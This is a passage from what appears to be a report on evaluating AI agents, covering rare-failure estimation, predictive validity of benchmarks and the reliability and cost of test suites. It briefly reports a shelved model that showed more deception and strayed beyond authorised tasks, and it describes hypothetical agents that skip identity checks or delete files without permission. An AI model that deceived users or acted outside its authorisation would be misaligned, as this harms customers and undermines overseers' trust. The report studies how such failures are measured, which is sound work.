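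A serious failure in a long run often takes several mistakes. The refund agent might open the wrong order, miss the mismatch in the customer's name, skip the identity check, issue the refund and confirm it without noticing the error. Splitting estimates the chance of each stage, given that the agent has reached the one before, and multiplies:

failure rate = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(stage 5, given stage 4)

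If each stage has a probability of 0.1, the failure rate is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

To estimate the failure rate, the developer starts 1,000 runs, of which about 100 open the wrong order. The scaffold saves the state of each of those runs at that point, and the developer starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, about ten from each. Roughly 100 of these miss the mismatch, and the developer repeats the process from there. Five rounds take 5,000 runs, most of which start partway through the task. In the ideal case, where every restart is independent and all saved states are equally likely to lead to the failure, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 21%. Counting failures directly would take about 2.2 million complete runs to be as precise.

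Splitting suits long runs because it leaves the model unaltered, so there are no importance weights to multiply, however many tokens the agent writes. Most of the computing also goes into runs that have already started to go wrong. Splitting avoids a weakness of the earlier milestone test, because each restart begins from a state the agent reached rather than one that evaluators prepared.

To do this, the scaffold must be able to save and restore the files, the database, any browser session, the model's input so far and the simulated customer. It can't undo an email sent to a real person. The restarted copies also need some randomness, or they will all do the same thing. If most of the final failures descend from just one of the first 100 saved states, they tell the developer much less than their number suggests. Every route to the failure must also pass through the stages. Otherwise the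 estimate will miss some failures, such as when an agent opens the right order but still pays a thief.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested splitting on a much simpler problem. They estimated how often a given token would be a model's top choice for the next token on random input. They defined the stages by a score, the gap between that token and the strongest alternative. At each stage, they discarded the model's internal states that scored too low, copied the others, varied the copies slightly and raised the required score.

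The models had one, two or four layers, and the probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024) had obtained the reference values in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. Even with that many inputs, a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times.

Splitting matched or beat the best earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A developer deciding whether to release an agent might prefer overestimates. Parulekar and Liu leave to future work the failures that take several steps, where splitting should help agent developers most.

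*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that also restarts partway through an output. It cuts a text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours unusual texts, then corrects for this bias with weights. The paper uses the method to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes something hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own token events, it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with more computing than their own method used. They suggest that a series of local changes to a text has trouble reaching isolated kinds of output.

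### Projecting from the riskiest prompts

Importance sampling and splitting can estimate the failure rate on a given prompt or task. A developer also needs to know what will happen when users send far more prompts than any test contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, estimates this from the riskiest prompts in a small test.

They first estimate each prompt's own failure probability, which can be above zero even if the prompt has never produced a failure. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the failure probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, they found that

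−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−b)

where c and b are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In an invented example, b is 0.3, which halves −ln Q(n) whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Projection |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Projection |

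Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts asked two Claude models and their base versions for dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

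These figures are for the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same information. A smaller experiment instead sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, and its average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The failure rate is an average over all prompts, so a developer can't get it from the riskiest prompt alone. The forecast in the study that comes closest to this average is the chance that at least one of n answers contains the fixed sentence. When that chance is small, it is roughly n times the average probability. Jones and colleagues projected it from 1,000 prompts to as many as 500,000 and were off by a factor of 20 on average. A developer could use such a forecast to tell a negligible risk from a likely one, but not to check whether a new model had halved the failure rate.

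The study simulated deployment with further prompts that the same model had written from the same instructions. The results therefore cover users who send more prompts of the same kind, but not people who find new uses for a model or attackers who change their approach after a refusal. Jones and colleagues list both as open problems.

Angell and colleagues later used their estimates for any harmful answer instead of the fixed sentence. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But this was a much easier test than projecting from 1,000 prompts to 90,000. The second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests would have had versions in both groups.

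### From short answers to long runs

| Study | Models | Output tested | What the evaluator must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Three small models | Answers to school maths problems | Adjustable inputs, correct answers, some failures |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Single answers | Examples of the failure, a judge, the model's weights |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | 10 to 50 tokens | A rule for the failure, a signal of getting closer, the model's weights |
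| Reichherzer and colleagues | Versions of Qwen3-8B | One-line expressions, short functions | Two versions of the model, token probabilities, a test for the failure |
| Parulekar and Liu | Models with one to four layers | One token | The exact token, the model's internal states |
| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | Children's stories | A score for the unusual property |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | A sentence, keyword or multiple-choice answer | The target output, prompts like those in use |

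None of these studies tested long agent runs or compared its estimates with failures after release. Jones and colleagues came closest to testing agents, by asking models multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They caution that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it is free to act.

Most of the methods also need a model's weights or token probabilities, which developers have for their own models but outside evaluators often lack. All the methods depend on the grader, because they estimate how often it would flag an output, including false alarms.

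An agent developer could combine splitting with importance sampling to keep the weights from becoming extreme. The scaffold would save ordinary runs just before the identity check, and the altered model would write only the next few hundred tokens. The developer would then multiply the estimated chance of skipping the check by the share of runs that reach it. Before trusting an estimate of 1 in 100,000, the developer could test the procedure on a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs and compare the result with a direct count. This test would use real trajectories and require modest compute, but agreement on the more common failure would not guarantee that the altered model skips the check for the same reasons as the original.

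## Predictive validity: when a test score forecasts an outcome

An estimate of 1 failure in 100,000 test runs helps a developer only if the agent also fails about that often once people are using it. Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts a later outcome measured independently of the test. It depends on the outcome as well as the test. A programming test might forecast how many bugs an agent will fix but not how often it will delete files it should have kept.

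### Stable scores and valid scores

A test is repeatable if it gives much the same result when rerun on the same agent. A grader that checks only whether refunds went through might give the refund agent 96% one week and 95% the next. The score is stable, but it can't forecast fraud losses because the grader doesn't detect skipped identity checks.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability or tendency its designers intended. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives agents 500 real issues from open-source software projects and grades their code by running tests on it. OpenAI points out that tests taken from the original project can be so strict that they reject correct solutions, because the programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. The suite could still rank agents in the right order if the strict tests lowered every agent's score equally. Even a flawless suite could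 forecast badly if users bring agents work that differs from the test tasks.

Agreement between tests is limited evidence that they predict an outcome, since two refund test suites that miss the same failures will agree. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a comparison of six agent benchmarks whose rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.32 can't both be excellent predictors of the same outcome, though both could be poor predictors even at 0.85.

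### Choosing an outcome and a forecast to beat

An outcome measure is the real-world quantity a test is meant to forecast, such as wrongly paid refunds per million runs. The developer should define it before release, including which events count and over what period. After release, the developer could choose from dozens of figures, such as complaints, reversed refunds and chats passed to staff, and at least one will probably have changed in the direction predicted from the test score.

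The outcome measurement also has to be independent of the test. If the developer searches real conversations with the same grader that marked the test, any failure the grader misses will be absent from both counts, and the forecast will look better than it was. Reports from customers and their banks would be a fairer check. A forecast can also look worse than it was if developers act on the test results. If a suite reveals skipped identity checks and the developer blocks refunds until the agent has made the check, few failures will follow, and the forecast will look wrong unless the evaluator accounts for the block.

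A forecast also needs a rival, and the simplest is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the last one. In this invented example, the rates are per 100,000 runs:

| Failure | Old model | Forecast for new model | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the identity check | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Pays the wrong person | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Refunds too much | 20 | 5 | 10 |

The suite correctly predicted whether each failure would become more or less common. But its rates were off by factors of 1.13, 1.67 and 2, while assuming no change would have been off by factors of 1.11, 1.2 and 2. A skill score puts the comparison into one number:

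skill = 1 − (average log error of the forecast / average log error of the naive forecast)

The score is based on log error, the logarithm of the factor by which a forecast is off. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that matches the naive forecast scores 0. This forecast scores −0.35, so a developer who wanted rates would have done better with the naive forecast.

Rankings based on test scores also need a baseline for comparison, such as release date. When models improve quickly, sorting them by release date works fairly well, and any score that rises over time will correlate with any outcome that improves over time.

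A new measure should also improve predictions beyond what a developer's existing measures allow. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) used the model's benchmark score and a few features of the task, such as how many different tools it involved, to predict whether individual runs would succeed. The study then added more detailed measures of the agent's behaviour. Each time, it fitted the formula to five models and predicted the results of a sixth. The extra measures did not reliably improve the predictions, although six models are too few to rule out an improvement. The study also predicted success in test runs rather than in deployment.

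### Ranking agents by what holds up elsewhere

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues for checking ranks on tasks that did not determine them. It bases this argument mainly on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents help maintain industrial equipment.

The mildest of the paper's three criteria holds back some of the scenarios. The second ranks agents on five of the benchmark's six subsets and tests them on the sixth, so a ranking on chillers might have to carry over to hydraulic pumps. The third, which is the hardest, rewrites scenarios without changing the underlying task, by paraphrasing the request, renaming a machine, rewording the dates or adding irrelevant details. The paper also commits to conditions that would refute its position, including a rank correlation of 0.85 or more on at least two of the three criteria, because ordinary leaderboards would then be stable enough.

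A competition with 149 teams provides some early evidence. On its planning track, ranks on the public leaderboard and in a hidden evaluation had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams. Public ranks therefore predicted hidden ranks moderately well, but the average score was 11.3 points lower in the hidden evaluation, so public scores were a poor guide to hidden scores. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45, which rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one.

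The paper also sketches a score for each configuration, meaning a model with its scaffold and settings:

score = α × average result − β × variation in rank out of sample − γ × spread of results across scenarios

It leaves the weights α, β and γ to later research, and the last term could penalise the wrong agents. That term uses the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scenario results. The earlier agents A and B both succeed 70% of the time. Over many runs, agent A scores 1 on the tasks it always solves and 0 on the others, so it gets the largest possible penalty. Agent B scores 0.7 on every task and gets no penalty, although its failures are the unpredictable ones.

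*Beyond Static Leaderboards* uses "predictive validity" to mean a correlation between two sets of test ranks. All three of its criteria apply within one benchmark, and it includes no new controlled experiments. The paper states that it has no data linking its rankings to deployed outcomes, such as how often operators override an agent or how many incidents occur. A leaderboard could therefore meet all three criteria and still predict incidents poorly.

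### Models that never reach users

Even a developer that records every incident has outcome data only for the models it releases. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved that month the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Nobody can now compare those test results with the model's behaviour in general use. The public incident record looks the same whether the tests prevented serious harm or exaggerated a small problem.

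Leaving out the worst scorers usually makes a good test look weaker. Suppose safety scores have a correlation of r with safe behaviour in use across all of a developer's models, and the developer releases only those above a pass mark. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, then

correlation among released models = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the scores among released models, divided by the standard deviation among all models. Let r be 0.7 and the scores follow a bell curve. If the developer releases the top half, u is 0.60 and the correlation falls to 0.51. If it releases only the top fifth, u is 0.47 and the correlation falls to 0.42.

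An analyst can recover the original figure from the lower one only if the score alone decided which models were released, and often other factors matter too. A developer might release a model with a worrying score to a few monitored users and require a person to approve each refund, but release a model with a good score to everyone without those safeguards. If the first model then causes fewer incidents per million runs, it will look as though models with lower safety scores are safer.

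Comparing models under the same safeguards would remove that distortion. If a model fails its tests, a developer can get partial evidence from limited internal use or from replaying past traffic, but neither measures how often incidents would occur in general use.

### Code that passes the tests

Programming offers some of the clearest comparisons between task scores and an outcome outside the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified accepts a patch (a proposed code change) if it passes the automated tests. Maintainers of real projects also want the code to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave everything else working.

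METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would review real contributions. The patches came from five models and covered 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so their decisions were a noisy measure of the outcome. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

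After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, compared with 35 points without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for style, but others were because the patch broke other code or did not solve the problem.

It was also unclear how well gains on the benchmark reflected real improvement. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of issues with a passing patch rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more than Opus 4, yet its code quality was better. Differences this small could be due to chance. Across all five models, the benchmark score rose faster than acceptance by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that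 were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. METR therefore does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. The result still shows that an agent that scores 60% can't necessarily resolve 60% of a project's issues without further help.

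*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap for current models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. An index can rank models correctly without showing whether the best one is good enough for a particular job.

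Test suites can also underestimate agents, because most stop a run after a fixed amount of text or number of steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which each tenfold increase in tokens produced a similar gain in performance, up to 50 million tokens. A developer who tested for dangerous hacking ability with a tight token limit would underestimate what an attacker could achieve with more tokens.

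### Trials of time saved

A company may care more about whether an agent saves its staff time than about whether the agent can finish a task alone. METR (2026) has run two trials in which experienced open-source developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so someone forecasting from the benchmark could easily have predicted that AI would save time.

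The second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The missing developers and tasks were probably among the most informative cases, as with shelved models.

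Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem, but their estimates can be too high. Developers in the first trial substantially overestimated how much AI sped them up. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants were assigned the same task. They had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The design works well for comparing two models, but it covers only one task with a clear numerical goal, which is close to the kind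 of work already in test suites. It also does not measure how much either model helps compared with working alone.

### An evaluation index beside support tickets

Few companies publish both their test scores and what happened to their users. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) reports both for Zara, an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, the firm's reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews and marked them on a checklist covering nine areas, such as delays, interruptions and sound quality.

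The average score barely changed in that time. But a second reviewer joined in May, and he scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did. Once Zhang and Esposito corrected for who marked each interview, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations. Support tickets also suggested an improvement. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, and by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but the firm was running about twice as many interviews by the end.

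This agreement can't show that the evaluation programme made the agent better. The firm evaluated Zara throughout, so there is no period or group without evaluation to compare against. No entry in the agent's change log cites a reviewer's finding. About 63% of the changes came within a week of reviewers signing off their scores, compared with 67% expected by chance.

The data also cannot show that a more reliable agent caused the fall in complaints. The candidates changed over the summer. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for those posted in August. The share of people who complain after a bad interview may also have changed. The index and the tickets both moved fairly steadily in one direction, so any other steady trend could have produced the same agreement.

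It was also not a forecast, because the two measures cover overlapping months and the smoothed index uses later reviews to improve its estimates for earlier months. To test predictive validity, the firm could have predicted July's tickets from reviews up to the end of June, then compared that prediction with a naive forecast that July would be like June.

The index could be misleading about serious failures in particular. Around an update in April, it rose by 0.20 standard deviations while the share of interviews with a critical failure rose by 4.7 percentage points, although a fault in the recording system may account for some of those failures. When the firm tested another version before release, the reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 but the nine checklist scores hardly moved, so the checklist did not cover whatever had gone wrong.

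Scores also go out of date. Zara's reliability changed between updates for reasons not given in the change log. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new reviews, the uncertainty would be as large as the effect of the biggest update. Their estimate is based on only 14 batches of reviews, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks.

### How teams decide to deploy

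Many teams have no benchmark score to compare with an outcome. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Fifteen of them (75%) used no benchmark set, a collection of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. The other five teams built their own sets, mostly from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

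Pan and colleagues also surveyed people working on 86 deployed agents, though not everyone answered every question. People checked the outputs in 74% of cases, and a language model graded them in 52%. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The teams had practical reasons for working this way. Some customers have their own tools and rules, so no common test suite fits them all. In regulated industries, collecting and labelling test cases can take months. One team with an AI agent for insurance learned about mistakes only through later financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

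Teams that watch real use measure outcomes directly, but they learn about failures only after users encounter them. Restricting the agent's autonomy limits the damage, but it also means these teams learn little about how an agent would perform working alone for two days. The sample is skewed towards the researchers' own contacts and includes only agents that reached a pilot, so it can't show whether teams without benchmarks have more failed projects.

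A buyer needs to know how much human checking an agent's work will take, and the success rate can be a poor guide to that. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. For each agent, they looked for the cheapest rule that would reach a target accuracy by sending some cases to a clinician, then tested that rule, unchanged, on cases they had held back.

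Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better. Over 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, despite its slightly higher score. The held-back cases came from the same benchmark as the others, so a hospital would still need to compare these figures with the reviews and errors it recorded after adopting either agent.

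## Size, repetition and variety in an evaluation suite

A developer with money for more testing can spend it on new tasks, repeat runs of existing tasks, other kinds of work or other scaffolds. The choice matters because agent tests are expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a frontier model once on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs between $715 and $935. Doubling the number of tasks would double the cost, but for some purposes it would achieve almost nothing.

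### Why one model scores higher than another

Suppose model X completes 66% of a suite's refund tasks and model Y completes 60%. X may be better at everything, or only at customer service. It may work better with the developer's scaffold or on these particular refunds, or it may have been lucky. Generalizability theory, which psychologists set out in 1972 for measurements of human behaviour, divides the variation in scores among sources like these. It estimates the variance from each source, then calculates how much of it a given test design would average out.

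Only influences that favour one model over another can change a ranking. A refund request that confuses every model, for example, lowers all their scores equally, so it doesn't affect which model comes first.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated these parts from 29,923 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public set of agent test results from a Princeton group. The runs cover nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The variances below are the squares of the paper's estimated standard deviations, on a log-odds scale used for pass-or-fail results. Only their relative sizes matter here.

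| Part of the difference between models | Symbol | Variance | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting difference between the models | M | 0.61 | Nothing (this is the signal) |
| Model suits the benchmark | B | 0.27 | More benchmarks |
| Model suits the scaffold | S | 0.13 | More scaffolds |
| Model suits the scaffold on that benchmark | C | 0.30 | More of either |
| Model suits the particular task | T | 0.77 | More tasks |
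| Everything else, including luck | E | 3.29 | More runs |

Each source of error is divided by the number of times the design samples it. With b benchmarks, s scaffolds and t tasks per benchmark, and one run of each task with each scaffold,

ranking reliability = M / (M + B/b + S/s + C/(b × s) + T/(b × t) + E/(b × s × t))

Ranking reliability measures how consistently a test orders models, not how dependably an agent behaves. A value of 1 means the models would rank in the same order on similar new benchmarks, scaffolds and tasks, and 0 means their order is pure noise.

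If an evaluation uses 450 tasks from one benchmark and runs them with one scaffold, the task and luck terms shrink to less than 0.01 combined, but the other three terms stay at full size and total 0.70. The reliability is therefore 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.71), or 0.46. If the 450 tasks come from nine benchmarks instead, B and C are divided by nine, total error falls to 0.20, and the reliability rises to 0.75.

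| Benchmarks | Scaffolds | Tasks per benchmark | Ranking reliability | Random pair in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 0.46 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 0.46 | 74% |
| 1 | 2 | 225 | 0.55 | 77% |
| 9 | 1 | 50 | 0.75 | 83% |
| 9 | 2 | 25 | 0.83 | 87% |

The last column assumes that the scores follow bell curves, and a coin toss would get 50%. Every row except the second uses 450 runs per model. An unlimited supply of tasks from the same benchmark improves the ranking by less than 0.01, while a second scaffold improves it by 0.09 with the same number of runs. Hardy and colleagues' own figures, which account for uncertainty in the variances, are 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine.

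The value of repeat runs is harder to assess in this scheme because HAL rarely includes more than one run of the same task by the same agent. E therefore combines luck with any effect specific to a model and scaffold on a particular task. A run on a new task is at least as good for ranking as a repeat run, because it reduces the influence of luck just as much and also reduces that of task-specific effects.

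Run-to-run noise affects scores much more in some suites than in others. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in agents' scores came from this noise rather than the agent's configuration. At the other extreme, *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers a suite of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agreed, one run per task would give the same score, and the other 3,520 runs would be unnecessary. An evaluator can't tell from one run per task which situation applies, so it makes sense to repeat a sample of the tasks before deciding how many runs to do.

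### What more tasks cannot fix

Hardy and colleagues also analysed each of HAL's nine benchmarks separately. The same scores had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete agents, each a model with a fixed scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. When a model happens to suit its scaffold, the agent really is better, so a company buying that agent can count the advantage as signal, but a company that plans to put the model into its own scaffold has to treat it as error.

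Adding tasks barely helps the second company. With unlimited further tasks of the same kind, the largest gain in the reliability of the model ranking on any of the nine benchmarks would be about 0.10, from 0.57 to 0.67 on the airline tasks from τ-bench. On Online-Mind2Web, a suite of 300 tasks on live websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

These figures depend on which models and scaffolds were in the data. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and one or two specialised ones, so the estimates of how much scaffolds matter are rough. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from two scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58. Reliability also falls when the models are close in ability, however good the benchmark is. A suite that easily separates 2023 models from 2026 models might therefore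 be useless for choosing among this year's best three.

To check their estimates of the lasting differences between models, Hardy and colleagues compared them with results on four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and the improvement was not statistically clear on any single benchmark. Agreement with other tests also doesn't establish that the estimates predict what happens in use.

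The same approach gives a less encouraging result for safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied it to five models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks, and estimated a reliability of 0.25 for the combined ranking. The interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be anywhere from worthless to very reliable. Most of the variation came from models doing well on one safety benchmark and badly on another. Even with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, the projected reliability was only 0.51. The paper concludes that its data do not support using a single safety index to make deployment decisions.

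A failure rate is harder to measure than a ranking because harder tasks can raise every model's failure rate without changing the ranking. Hardy and colleagues calculated a separate reliability for scores, counting any shift that raises or lowers every model's score as error. Scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and on several their reliability stayed near zero even as more tasks made the ranking more reliable.

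### Cutting a suite without changing the ranking

If many tasks add little to a ranking, an evaluator can leave them out. Running all of HAL cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading tasks evenly over the nine benchmarks would give about the same reliability for $19,000, and that 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of 0.71 for about $8,100. They also ranked the models on random subsets of 15 tasks per benchmark, and these rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. But models moved by about four places on average, and in 17% of the subsets a different model came first.

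Choosing the tasks carefully works better than drawing them at random. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts passed. If a task's pass rate is p, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

A task's pass rate multiplied by its failure rate is 0.25 if agents pass it half the time and about 0.01 if they pass it 99% of the time. It would therefore take about 25 of the easier tasks to provide as much information about how two agents rank as one of the harder tasks.

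On seven benchmarks, the filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. Agents' rankings on the remaining tasks usually had a correlation above 0.9 with their rankings on the full suite, even for agents using a scaffold that was not in the data used to select the tasks. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. Random subsets of the same size are a fairer comparison. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, random subsets did just as well as the filter, with an average correlation of 0.98. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the filter had a correlation of 0.90 and random subsets averaged 0.78. The filter's main advantage was avoiding the unrepresentative subsets that random selection can produce, such as one from Online-Mind2Web with a correlation of only 0.54.

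The smaller suites predicted agents' scores much less reliably than their rankings. Ndzomga measured score predictions with R², the share of the variation in full-suite scores that the smaller suite could predict. Averaged over all the ways of choosing tasks, R² fell from 0.74 to 0.50 when the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, while the rank correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.87. Ndzomga therefore advises evaluators to report rankings from a reduced suite and to avoid the filter for claims about absolute capability. The filter also needs results from at least five to ten earlier agents and enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a suite of scientific programming problems, had only four such tasks out of 65.

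The fraction of tasks needed to compare agents varies widely between suites. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026), 15% of AppWorld's tasks were enough to reproduce the full benchmark's decisions, but 90% were needed for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left more than a quarter of the comparisons between agents unresolved. For agents that operate a desktop computer, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *CUA-Speedrun* that 50 of OSWorld's 295 tasks were enough to rank the agents, but that they needed 52 of the 63 tasks in its harder successor.

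An evaluator can also save money by shortening runs. Shi and colleagues describe a public run in which an agent correctly fixed a bug at step 23, then tested the fix for 22 more steps. Their program, EarlyEval, learns from other agents' trajectories on the same benchmark to recognise when a run is about to succeed or fail. It stops the run once its confidence is high enough and records the predicted result.

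On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of the runs early and correctly predicted the outcomes of 95% of those. It saved 26% of the steps, changed each agent's success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average, and kept the ranking of 16 agents almost intact. A looser threshold saved 63% of the steps but changed the success rates by 4.1 points. Across all three benchmarks tested, the recommended settings saved 13% to 26% of the steps.

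EarlyEval was better at predicting failure than success. On Terminal-Bench, when the training data included no agent with the same scaffold, only 69% of its success predictions were correct at the recommended setting. Shi and colleagues used only its failure predictions to rank agents on that benchmark.

### The tasks that a ranking can spare

Tasks that agents nearly always pass do little to help rank them, but these tasks often make up most of the work in real use, so rare failures on them can cause most of the harm. Neither Ndzomga nor Shi and colleagues tested their methods on rare harmful failures, so the conflict between ranking agents and measuring risk is an inference from how the methods work.

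Suppose people send a refund agent 2 million requests a week, of which 95% are routine and 5% are hard. The current model fails harmfully in 1 of 2,000 routine cases and 1 of 200 hard ones. A new model halves the failure rate on hard cases but doubles it on routine ones:

| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful failures in routine cases, per week | 950 | 1,900 |
| Harmful failures in hard cases, per week | 500 | 250 |
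| Total per week | 1,450 | 2,150 |
| Failure rate on a suite of hard cases only | 0.5% | 0.25% |

A suite that kept only the hard cases would show the new model failing half as often as the old one, even though the number of harmful failures would rise by almost half. It would also put the new model's failure rate at more than twice its real level.

A high pass rate is also weak evidence that a task is safe, since an agent can complete a refund while skipping the identity check. Agents could even break the rules most often on a task that they all pass.

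Stopping runs early can also hide harmful actions. After fixing the bug at step 23, an agent might delete a file or publish the change without permission, but EarlyEval would have recorded a success and ended the run before then. It predicts the final pass or fail, so a developer who wants to count harmful actions needs the whole run. Stopping early also saves the most in long runs, which give an agent the most opportunities to act unexpectedly.

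A developer can keep two suites. A short suite of medium-difficulty tasks is good for comparing each week's version of an agent with the last. The risk estimate before release needs a separate sample, in which easy tasks appear as often as they do in real use and every run continues to the end.

### Better tests or more tests

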